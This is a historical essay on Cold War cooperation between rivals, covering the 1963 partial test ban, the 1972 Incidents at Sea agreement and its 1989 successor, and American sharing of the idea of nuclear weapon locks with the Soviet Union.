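A modest number of inspections a year might deter a government from cheating if it could not predict which tremors inspectors would visit. In February 1960 the United States proposed a test ban that would exempt underground tests below a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. It later asked to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above that level, which came to about 20 inspections a year.

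The leaders meant to settle the number at a summit in Paris in May 1960. On the first of that month Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit failed. Afterwards the positions moved as follows, according to the documents that Burr and Montford collected:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 a year |
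| Spring 1961 | as few as 12 | no new offer |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none, with each side relying on its own instruments |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, and privately as few as 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | no figure | none |

The United States reduced the number of on-site inspections it demanded partly because a research programme called Vela had corrected the earthquake estimates. Khrushchev's December 1962 offer of two or three inspections a year may have started from a misunderstanding. He claimed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that a number in that range would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter backed him.

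By January 1963 the two governments were only two inspections apart, although the Soviets did not know it. Burr and Montford still doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty, and the evidence supports them. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying "to introduce spies into USSR", and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He had some grounds for suspicion, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into Soviet territory. Each visit would therefore have been worth more to Washington than to Moscow.

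Kennedy also could not count on approval at home. Conservative senators were already attacking his verification terms as too weak. In an April memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) rejected any treaty that banned tests too small to detect, because they assumed the Soviets would continue such tests while the United States obeyed. They added that only testing "in all environments" could keep the country ahead in every area of nuclear weapons technology.

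### What instruments could detect from outside

A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water avoided the dispute over inspectors. Explosions in the open air leave debris that aircraft can collect far from the site, and send out sound waves and electromagnetic pulses. The United States already had a network of sensors around the Soviet Union. When the Soviets broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost as it happened, and analysts estimated its force at about 150 kilotons before any other data arrived. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban that each country would check with its own equipment, a method known as verification by national means.

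In July 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed the gaps in national means of verification. They thought the Soviets could probably get away with an occasional explosion of up to 20 kilotons high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere, a small one under water, or a very large one in space. They also worried about proving a violation, because American experts would have to agree that one had occurred and then convince other governments with evidence that might be ambiguous. But they accepted that a treaty of this kind needed no on-site inspection, which removed the obstacle that had defeated the comprehensive ban.

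The idea of a partial ban was several years old by then, and its early supporters included people who wanted to go on testing. Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, looked for a way to exempt underground tests as early as September 1958. John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed in January 1959 that the United States ban atmospheric tests and allow underground ones until experts had solved the verification problem. Eisenhower offered Khrushchev something close to this in April 1959, and Khrushchev refused. Kennedy and Macmillan tried again in 1961 and 1962.

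### Khrushchev, Kennedy and China

Khrushchev rejected a partial ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963, then accepted one in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July. Most of the evidence about his reasons comes from American cables and intelligence reports, so it is a more reliable guide to what Washington believed than to what Moscow intended.

The missile crisis had made both sides more interested in a test ban, and Khrushchev called Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June 1963 the best by any president since Roosevelt. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had met Khrushchev secretly several times to try to resolve the dispute over inspections, influenced the speech. The Soviets also feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. The CIA told the Joint Chiefs in a briefing that Khrushchev also wanted calmer relations in Europe so that he could cut defence spending.

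The Soviet quarrel with China was probably at least as important. China and the Soviet Union had been allies, but by 1963 they were openly accusing each other of betraying communism, and China was building its own bomb. While the American envoy, Averell Harriman, negotiated the treaty in Moscow, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was also there, attacking Soviet policy. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people who refused to give up atmospheric testing. At an embassy reception, the Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow call China to account when it held its first test.

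Kennedy also had China in mind. He and his advisers discussed military action against its nuclear programme, and he told Harriman to find out whether the Soviets might cooperate. Khrushchev showed no interest and said the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had the bomb. Unlike the hotline, the treaty arose partly from each country's wish to put pressure on a third, as well as from fear of an event that would harm both.

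### The Chiefs' price

In July 1963 the Chiefs expected that without atmospheric tests the armed forces could not measure how well their missile silos would survive a nearby nuclear explosion, study the effects of battlefield weapons or develop the best possible defence against incoming missiles. The Soviets had also learned more about very large bombs, and in October 1961 had exploded one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The Chiefs expected the treaty to prevent the United States from catching up in these weapons, while the Soviets could still use underground tests to catch up in small weapons, where the Americans led.

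Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, looked at much the same evidence as the generals but expected the opposite. He had told Kennedy in 1962 that a ban would probably favour the United States because it was already ahead, and he told the West German chancellor that the treaty would leave the Americans with technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". Both he and the generals were thinking about relative gains, but they disagreed about which side would gain more.

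Kennedy kept this disagreement quiet while the talks went on. In a White House recording on the Acronym Institute's page of test ban documents, he worries that the Chiefs might meet and declare even an atmospheric ban a threat, and that their conclusion might leak while Harriman was in Moscow: "God we would be in a terrible shape." The memorandum calling the treaty disadvantageous, which the Chiefs' staff had marked top secret, was dated the second day of Harriman's talks.

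General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, persuaded the other Chiefs to accept the treaty. Walter Poole writes in the official history of the Joint Chiefs (2011) that civilian officials regarded this as one of Taylor's main achievements, and that the other Chiefs tended to see him as the civilians' representative among them. In May 1963 the White House had announced that it was replacing the head of the navy and keeping General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, for only one more year. Poole attributes both decisions to other disputes, so they do not prove that anyone pressured the Chiefs over the treaty.

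In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*, Taylor wrote that military considerations were "not the exclusive determinants" of the treaty's merits and asked the State Department for advice on the rest. This led to the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeated most of their July objections. But they now called the progress that the Soviets might make by cheating "a relatively minor factor", where in July they had seen "significant opportunities for cheating". They had consulted the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and others in the meantime, but cited no new technical finding to explain the change.

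They asked for four safeguards, and they made their support depend on them:

- an "aggressive" and continuing programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better equipment for detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Atomic Energy Commission had drafted a similar plan in February, before the White House decided to negotiate a partial ban, because officials knew they would have to win over the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories. Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's advisers, later said that the Chiefs demanded a "high price".

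The Chiefs also argued that the treaty might widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, and that "a further division of our enemy" would make up for some lost technology. Their greatest fear was that the Western public would relax. They ended the main part of their argument by warning that "militant Communism remains committed to the destruction of our society".

The Chiefs recommended a treaty with the Soviet Union in a secret document that described the Soviets as a mortal enemy, which is strong evidence against the claim that security framing rules out cooperation. The episode weakens but does not refute the middle version of the claim, that rivals cooperate only where neither has to give up an advantage it wants. The Chiefs gave up tests they had said they wanted, but they did so after the president had overruled them, and he and McNamara thought the treaty preserved the American lead.

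### The Senate

Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Burr and Montford judge that open opposition from the Chiefs would have doomed this one. Taylor testified for it alongside McNamara, the secretary of state, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and McCone, who by then ran the CIA. LeMay was less enthusiastic. He said he would probably have recommended against the treaty if it had still been a proposal, but he supported ratification now that the government had signed it, according to a press report from that August, *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* (Papers Past).

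General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, testified against the treaty behind closed doors without warning McNamara. Strauss, Teller and John Foster, the director of Livermore, opposed it in the public hearings. Teller campaigned against the treaty even though it exempted underground tests, which he had once looked for a way to do. The Federation of American Scientists, whose witnesses spoke in favour, reported that the Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the treaty by 16 votes to 1. A subcommittee on military preparedness under Senator John Stennis found "serious-perhaps even formidable" military and technical disadvantages.

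The Senate's two party leaders then suggested that Kennedy put his promises in writing. In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test*, Kennedy (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four matched the Chiefs' safeguards, promising vigorous underground testing, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, better detection and strong laboratories. The other four answered particular worries. One, suggested by Eisenhower, confirmed that the treaty would not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war, and another confirmed that the United States still did not recognize East Germany. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

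### Protesters, scientists and generals

The original pressure for a ban came from public alarm over fallout, which no security official could have produced. That alarm led Eisenhower to stop testing against the advice of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. It also made atmospheric tests embarrassing. In April 1962, Kennedy had just approved a new series and was anxious that a Nevada explosion might produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph. Scientists outside the weapons programme helped turn the alarm into a workable proposal, and by 1963 the treaty had wide public approval.

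Officials responsible for security also helped bring about the treaty. Kennedy and McNamara feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers and hoped a ban would slow the spread of weapons and put pressure on China. The weapons establishment mostly influenced the treaty's terms. It had insisted on underground testing since 1958, and the treaty allowed it. This exemption was also compatible with the protesters' most concrete demand, to keep fallout out of milk, because underground tests that stay sealed release no fallout.

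The Chiefs' support made ratification possible, but other people had already created the demand for the treaty. Nothing in the Chiefs' papers of 1963 suggests that they would have proposed one, and they opposed a comprehensive ban to the end.

### Testing after 1963

The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere. In 1961 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had tested more than 200 weapons, most of them in the open air. France and China refused to sign, calling the treaty hypocritical. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific until the mid-1970s, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980.

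After the treaty, the Americans and Soviets kept testing underground, and they tested more than ever. By the two governments' later official counts, the United States set off about 700 more explosions before it stopped in 1992, and the Soviet Union nearly 500 before it stopped in 1990, each about twice the country's total before the treaty. The National Security Archive (2013) published documents showing that radioactive gas and particles from some of both countries' underground explosions crossed borders, which raised the question of whether they had broken the treaty. The two governments mostly refrained from accusing each other in public.

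Critics are right that the treaty let the arms race continue underground, and the safeguards were meant to have that effect. Kennedy had promised the Senate vigorous testing to get the votes. The readiness programme alone, which kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests, cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended it in 1993. The treaty may also have weakened the case for a comprehensive ban, because it removed the fallout that had upset people most.

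But critics have to compare the treaty with what else was available in 1963. Negotiations for a comprehensive ban had failed over inspections, and the most likely alternative was more atmospheric testing. By comparison, the treaty ended most fallout and required only modest military concessions. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, adds that it "contributed to slowing proliferation by making nuclear weapons tests much more expensive".

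It is harder to establish that the treaty opened the way to later agreements, since one treaty can follow another without depending on it. Officials at the American arms control agency predicted in February 1963 that a test ban would do little by itself to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but would improve the chances of other measures that might. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The same officials also predicted, wrongly, that a ban could press France and China to stop testing early. Negotiators did not finish a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. On-site checks of the kind Khrushchev had refused came a quarter of a century later, in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground explosions at the test sites.

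## How did two rival navies agree on rules for meeting at sea?

The Incidents at Sea agreement sets rules for American and Soviet warships and military aircraft that meet on or over the high seas, the waters outside any country's territory. John Warner, the American secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The two navies worked out these rules themselves, and the rules covered encounters their own captains had every day, whereas the Joint Chiefs had accepted the test ban only after Kennedy had committed the country to it.

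### Collisions

Until the mid-1960s the Soviet navy mostly stayed near its own coasts. It then began to operate on every ocean and constantly met the American fleet. Soviet ships aimed weapons and shone searchlights at American carrier groups, fired flares, and manoeuvred dangerously close while the Americans were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. The naval historian David Winkler describes these tactics in a colloquium paper published in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who became head of the American navy in 1970, called the encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He had taken part in one himself in 1962, as captain of a destroyer facing a Soviet frigate in the Baltic.

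On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. A second Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* the next day. The *Walker* had been trying to keep Soviet ships from disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*, according to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, suggested letting the navy open fire in such cases. On 16 April 1968 President Johnson's government instead invited the Soviets to hold talks on safety at sea. Five weeks later a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water, killing its whole crew. The Soviets still did not take up the invitation.

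American statements always blamed the Russians, but Zumwalt admitted that "it took two to play the game". Gorshkov complained that American warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them, and the Soviets protested most about jets flying low over ships. Both navies risked the same kind of accident. Rear Admiral Robert Hilton, who later served on American delegations, wrote that neither country wanted its officers' imprudence to damage valuable ships or turn an incident into a confrontation between governments.

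### Why Moscow accepted in 1970

The Soviet foreign ministry accepted the American proposal on 10 November 1970. The evening before, the British carrier *Ark Royal* had collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Mediterranean, killing Soviet sailors. An American diplomat in Moscow wondered whether the collision had prompted the decision. Winkler doubts it, since no bureaucracy works that fast. The diplomat also suggested that Moscow wanted to make up for a quarrel over an American general whose aircraft had strayed into Soviet Armenia in a storm. Winkler thinks the quarrel explains why Moscow accepted on that date, but not why it decided to accept.

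A better explanation is that the Soviet navy had grown faster than its supply of experienced captains. In Leningrad in October 1971, Captain Robert Congdon of the American delegation met a young Soviet commander whose hands were shaking. A senior Soviet officer took Congdon aside and told him that the navy had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties who had trained on the new weapons. Some of them might lack the maturity and skill to command, he said, and this was one reason the Soviets had invited the Americans. Congdon was paraphrasing the conversation twenty years later, so the wording is uncertain, but it is unusual for an officer to tell a rival that his own side might cause an accident.

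The Soviets had other motives. Their merchant fleet had grown from two million tons of cargo capacity at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million, and Western navies could easily harass it. An agreement would also give the Soviet navy, long the junior service, a formal relationship with its American counterpart that no other Soviet service had. Nearly all the evidence for these motives comes from American officers and observers.

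The American navy still saw the Soviets as a threat when it agreed to talks. In March 1971, seven months before the first round, Zumwalt told a Senate committee that if the two navies fought a conventional war, "we would lose".

### Two rounds of talks

Warner, then the navy's undersecretary, led the American delegation, and Admiral Vladimir Kasatonov, Gorshkov's deputy, led the Soviet one. They met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. When the Americans landed in Moscow, their hosts drove them into the city in a limousine motorcade and assured them that they would not face the usual hindrances because the Soviet navy was running the visit. Smith writes in the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that each session lasted only nine days because naval staffs kept the discussion practical and out of the political limelight.

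It made sense to leave the work to sailors because the promises concerned ship handling, which diplomats could not judge. Diplomacy had also produced mixed results in earlier military encounters, according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*. After Soviet fighters began attacking American surveillance aircraft in the late 1940s, the two governments exchanged notes and aired their grievances at the United Nations.

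By the end of the first round, the delegations agreed on most points except distance. The Soviets wanted a fixed limit on how close a ship or aircraft could come to the other side's. They were worried about inexperienced captains, and a number is easier to enforce than an instruction to be careful. The Americans refused, partly because they feared setting a precedent in wider negotiations on the law of the sea, and partly because they would lose more intelligence than the Soviets. American warships made hundreds of visits to foreign ports and let the public on board, while Soviet ships were much harder to see up close, so the Americans had more to learn from approaching them at sea.

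The delegations also left out encounters between submerged submarines, which the American navy did not want to discuss. American submarines depended on trailing Soviet ones undetected, and rules for these encounters would have meant admitting that they happened.

These omissions support the middle version of the critics' claim, since each one let the American navy keep an advantage. Both navies did give up harassment, which the Soviets had used to show their displeasure at Western ships in nearby waters and to impress non-aligned countries. But harassment was worth less to the Soviets than close surveillance was to the Americans, and the Soviets signed without the fixed distances they had wanted.

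### What the agreement requires

The agreement obliges captains to follow the international collision regulations, the traffic rules of the sea, to the letter and in spirit. Its other rules deal with what warships do to each other on purpose. Pedrozo goes through them article by article:

- Ships near each other must stay well clear, and must not hinder the movements of the other side's formations.
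- A ship that is watching another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and must not manoeuvre in ways that embarrass or endanger it.
- Ships must keep out of the way of a vessel that is launching or recovering aircraft or taking on supplies.
- Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks on each other. Ships must not launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges, and aircraft must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

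The ban on simulated attacks is probably the most important rule. A gun crew cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one until it ends, and a captain who thinks he is under attack may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. Lighting up a ship's bridge at night blinds the officers steering it.

Ships in sight of each other must signal their intentions with flags, lights or sounds. Both navies use the International Code of Signals, in which a short group of letters stands for a whole sentence, so neither crew needs to know the other's language. The code was written for ordinary shipping, so the two navies added their own table of signals for military activities. U.S. Navy (2008) instructions still included that table.

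Each side must also warn others of any activity that might endanger ships or aircraft, generally three to five days in advance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary. Neither side has to explain the purpose of the activity.

The navies exchange information about incidents through naval attachés at their embassies, and their delegations meet every year to review the agreement. The first meeting led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. The protocol also helped the Soviets protect their merchant fleet.

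### One encounter, from sighting to review

Suppose a Soviet destroyer is following an American carrier in the Norwegian Sea. The agreement allows this as long as the destroyer stays far enough away. To launch aircraft, the carrier must turn into the wind and hold a steady course, and its captain signals before doing this. The destroyer must then keep clear, because a ship crossing the carrier's bow could force the carrier to turn away while its aircraft are in the air and running low on fuel.

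If the destroyer cuts across anyway, the American captain has no right to retaliate. His crew record the time and position, take photographs and send a report to Washington. A naval officer there gives the details to the Soviet attaché, who passes them to his own navy's headquarters. Headquarters can then discipline the destroyer's captain, and neither government has to accuse the other in public. If the same thing keeps happening, the Americans raise it at the next annual review.

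In April 1980 the American ship *Harlan County* was watching a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Americans counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more followed the protest, on 20 and 26 April. In May an American delegation raised the incidents with the Soviet navy at the annual review in Moscow.

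### Fewer incidents

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. The figures, which he took from an article by a retired admiral, come without a definition of an incident, so a collision and an aggressive turn may each count as one. The total also depends on what captains choose to report. The U.S. Navy has since told its officers that they underreport incidents with Russian forces, which weakens the American position at the annual reviews.

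The decline in incidents is more certain than the exact numbers. John Lehman, the navy secretary who oversaw a huge expansion of the American fleet in the 1980s and had little reason to praise the Soviets, said in 1985 that incidents had become far rarer than before the agreement. In 1983 he had explained that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets in turn complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

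Better relations between the two governments in the early 1970s and the young Soviet captains' growing experience may also have contributed to the decline. What happened when relations got worse is a better test of the rules.

### Crises, and the Black Sea

The agreement's first test came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and the American government put its forces on worldwide alert. Pedrozo writes that no serious incident occurred between the two navies, thanks in part to the agreement.

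The two navies kept meeting every year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which ended most of the friendly contacts between their countries. At the 1980 review the Americans refused to take part in lavish entertainment outside Moscow. Their hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet delegates had toured New York and Newport in 1979, and in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. Winkler still calls the meetings of the early 1980s cordial.

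In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then interfered with the American search for the wreckage, but stopped after the Americans warned them. Winkler's account of the warning draws on the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, who called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of his 1985 study. At the next review, in May 1984, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found that the Soviet officers "really, really did everything possible to preserve the agreement".

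Moscow let its admirals keep meeting the Americans even in the year it rejected a direct link between the two militaries. According to Winkler's dissertation, this annual review had become their only direct contact, and with small exceptions the crews of ships and aircraft behaved professionally even as changes in American strategy brought them together more often. This is evidence against the weak version of the critics' claim, that agreements on security matters break more easily.

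The 1972 agreement did not prevent the collisions of 12 February 1988, when two Soviet warships deliberately rammed the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships had entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territory, to assert a right of passage that the Soviets did not recognize there. The agreement's rules applied to the high seas and did not settle who could sail where. In September 1989 the two governments issued a joint interpretation of the law of passage, which removed the cause of the dispute.

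### The 1989 agreement

On 12 June 1989 the two countries signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which took effect on 1 January 1990. It extended the approach of 1972 to all the armed forces, including those on land. It deals with four kinds of activity:

- entering the other side's territory by accident;
- using lasers in ways that could injure people or damage equipment;
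- hampering the other side's forces in "special caution areas" that both governments have designated;
- interfering with command and control networks, the systems through which commanders give orders.

Each could look like the start of an attack. A commander whose radios suddenly fail may conclude that the enemy is jamming them before a strike. The agreement requires the armed forces to refrain from the last three activities near each other, and lets local commanders contact each other directly to resolve incidents peacefully.

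The most senior military officers of the two countries, General Mikhail Moiseyev and Admiral William Crowe, signed the agreement on dangerous military activities. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, from Stanford University, notes that military officers headed the negotiations for the first time. The chief American negotiator in 1972, Warner, was a civilian. *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that officials of both countries said the agreement covered only unintentional acts and would not prevent another shootdown like that of the Korean airliner.

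### The navies or the summit

Warner and Gorshkov signed the 1972 agreement during President Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, so politicians may have done more than the sailors to bring it about. The summit certainly affected the timing. Nixon announced his visit on 12 October 1971, the week the talks began, and the second round finished days before he left for Moscow. According to a review of Winkler's later book, reprinted by Khabarhub, the announcement gave the negotiations urgency and legitimacy. The deadline may also explain why the Soviets dropped their demand for fixed distances.

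But the Americans had proposed the talks before Nixon took office, and the Soviets had accepted eleven months before he announced his trip. The summit does not explain why both navies wanted rules, or why they kept to them in the 1980s, when little of its goodwill remained. Their ships had been colliding for years before the two governments let the navies negotiate. Political leaders made the talks possible, but the navies mostly determined what the rules were and whether they worked.

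Winkler argues that the naval channels changed behaviour at sea more than ordinary diplomacy did. He was a naval reserve officer who worked on the agreement himself, so he is not a neutral judge, and much of his evidence comes from officers who attended the reviews. Their stories suggest that personal relations mattered. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes Vice Admiral Weinel's arrival in Moscow a year after some luggage went missing at an earlier meeting. The Soviet officers who met him were all looking at their watches, and when his bags appeared after about four minutes, Admiral Alekseyev proudly told him that he could collect them.

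After the *Harlan County* incidents in 1980, the American delegation went to Moscow for the annual review because the agreement required it and a lawyer insisted on it. The head of the American navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, had considered postponing the review, and Defense Department officials had thought of delaying it or moving it to Vienna even before that. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked them out of it by arguing that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations.

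## Why did the United States tell the Soviet Union how it locked its nuclear weapons?

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Pentagon official gave a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, describing the locks the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons. Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviets to hear about these permissive action links (PALs) and fit similar locks to their own weapons, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would threaten Americans too.

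Nobody negotiated over the locks, and the Soviets promised nothing in return. The Americans shared the idea behind the locks, but no drawings or hardware. By the 1990s the locks had become much harder to explain, and American officials and scientists considered sharing them with Russia, China and Pakistan. The United States worked with Russia on protecting its warheads but gave China and Pakistan no help with locks.

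### A switch with a code

The United States first wanted locks on its nuclear weapons because of its allies. By 1960 it had placed weapons in Europe for other NATO forces to use in a war, and at some bases little more than an American guard prevented an allied pilot from taking a bomb. Kennedy and his security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) also lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among those the locks should stop, but gives allies as the original reason.

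*Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (Executive Office of the President, 1962) sets out a crash programme by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to lock American nuclear weapons in Europe. The American military had long resisted locks because officers worried that they might jam in a war and would take decisions away from them.

A nuclear weapon explodes when an electrical charge fires the detonators around its core at the same instant. An early permissive action link (PAL) was an electromechanical switch that kept the weapon from arming until someone entered a four-digit code. On some bombs, the pilot entered the code with a controller in the cockpit. Higher commanders held the code and would send it with the order to fire, so neither the soldiers guarding a bomb nor an enemy who overran the base could use the bomb on their own.

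A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities. At ten seconds each, someone left alone with the weapon could try them all in about 28 hours. A skilled engineer might not need the code if he could reach the switch and wire around it.

Later PALs dealt with both weaknesses. Designers lengthened the codes to six and then twelve digits, made the lock shut down after a few wrong tries, and buried it deep inside the warhead. Some weapons could accept several codes, so commanders could unlock some weapons and leave the rest locked. The most advanced designs reportedly also encrypt some of the information the weapon needs to fire properly, so a bomb with its lock cut out would not work. Other designs disable the weapon if somebody tampers with it. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing a PAL would be extremely difficult.

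The details of modern locks remain secret because the lock is part of the weapon's design. An engineer can explain an early PAL without revealing anything else about the bomb, but explaining a modern one may require saying how the detonators fire and what would stop them.

### Ann Arbor, Pugwash and Chicago

In the Ann Arbor speech, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed steps the United States could take on its own to make war less likely, and the locks were a good example. A speech could contain only what the government was willing to publish, and Soviet diplomats could read it as easily as anyone else. Speaking publicly also spared both governments a negotiation in which the Soviets might have had to discuss the weaknesses of their own controls.

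In 1963, attendees at the Pugwash conference, one of a series of informal meetings between scientists from both blocs, received a briefing on the locks. Americans also shared the idea at a meeting in Chicago. Soviet scientists could take the idea home from such meetings without either government making a formal offer.

At that point the Americans were recommending something they had not yet decided whether to use on their own most important missiles. In a memorandum of 10 August, *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Department of Defense put off deciding whether to fit PALs to the Minuteman, the intercontinental missile that the Air Force was then installing in silos, until it had considered a feasibility study.

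Critics of sharing the idea of locks argued that they might make the Soviets less careful. Western analysts believed that the Soviet Union stored many of its warheads away from the missiles and bombers that would carry them. Mounting them would take time, which gave the United States more warning of an attack. If Soviet leaders came to trust their locks, they might mount the warheads and keep the missiles ready to fire, which would shorten that warning and make a false alarm more dangerous.

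American experience supports the objection. Kennedy had held back weapons from Europe until locks were on the way, and once locks made the weapons seem safer, the United States could spread them more widely there. But in a serious crisis the Soviets would probably have taken their warheads out of storage even without locks, and an unlocked warhead on a missile is more dangerous than a locked one. Whether Soviet locks made Americans safer therefore depended on what the Soviets would have done without them, which nobody in Washington knew.

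The Soviets eventually put coded controls on nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence that the American speech or the meetings led them to do so. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about officers with nuclear weapons, and in the early years they reportedly gave custody of the warheads to the KGB, the security police, instead of the army. Their engineers could also have thought of a combination lock without American help.

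Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that by 1994 his colleagues suspected Russia had helped China with PALs. Their suspicion implies that they thought Russia had locks worth copying, though it doesn't show where the Russians got them. Americans certainly told the Soviets about the locks, but whether this did any good is much harder to establish.

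### Ideas and know-how

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, makes the most developed argument about why such sharing succeeds or fails. Ding argues that a nuclear power may want its rival's weapons to be safe but be unable to pass on the technology without revealing too much about its own weapons. He argues that how hard this is depends on how complex the technology is.

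A country can share a simple device by explaining the idea behind it. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could block a weapon's arming circuit, they could build their own, and neither side had to show the other a bomb. Sharing a complex device also requires tacit knowledge, know-how that can't be fully written down and that specialists pass on through repeated contact. Engineers have to discuss what failed and why, often with people who know the weapon that the lock must fit. They may reveal secrets in doing so, and each side needs some confidence that the other isn't there mainly to spy. In Ding's account, this confidence comes from years of earlier work together. Two governments that both want to share a complex lock may therefore fail because their scientists hardly know each other.

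Ding tests the argument on four cases in which, on his reading, American officials thought that sharing was worthwhile:

| Country and period | What had to pass between the two sides | Earlier contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Very little | Americans passed on the idea |
| China, 1990–99 | Know-how about complex devices | Visits, but little joint technical work on weapons | No American help with locks |
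| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Know-how about complex devices | Almost none | No American help with locks |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Know-how about complex devices | Joint measurements of nuclear tests, then laboratory exchanges | Joint work on warhead security |

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL case to urge early contact between experts, but warns against help that would also advance Chinese capabilities.

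### Measuring each other's explosions

American and Soviet weapons scientists began working together on a large scale in 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. The experiment let each side measure an explosion at the other's test site, first in Nevada in August and then near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September.

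The American method used an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments recorded how fast it shortened. A more powerful explosion crushes the cable faster. To take the measurement, each side had to let the other's scientists drill, lay cable and set up equipment a few metres from a live nuclear device. The scientists had to agree on the geology, the equipment and what each would be allowed to see, and they lived at each other's test sites for weeks.

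The treaty took effect in 1990, and the scientists kept in touch. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team, became Russia's minister of atomic energy after the Soviet Union broke up. Hecker first visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, and the American and Russian laboratories then began working together directly.

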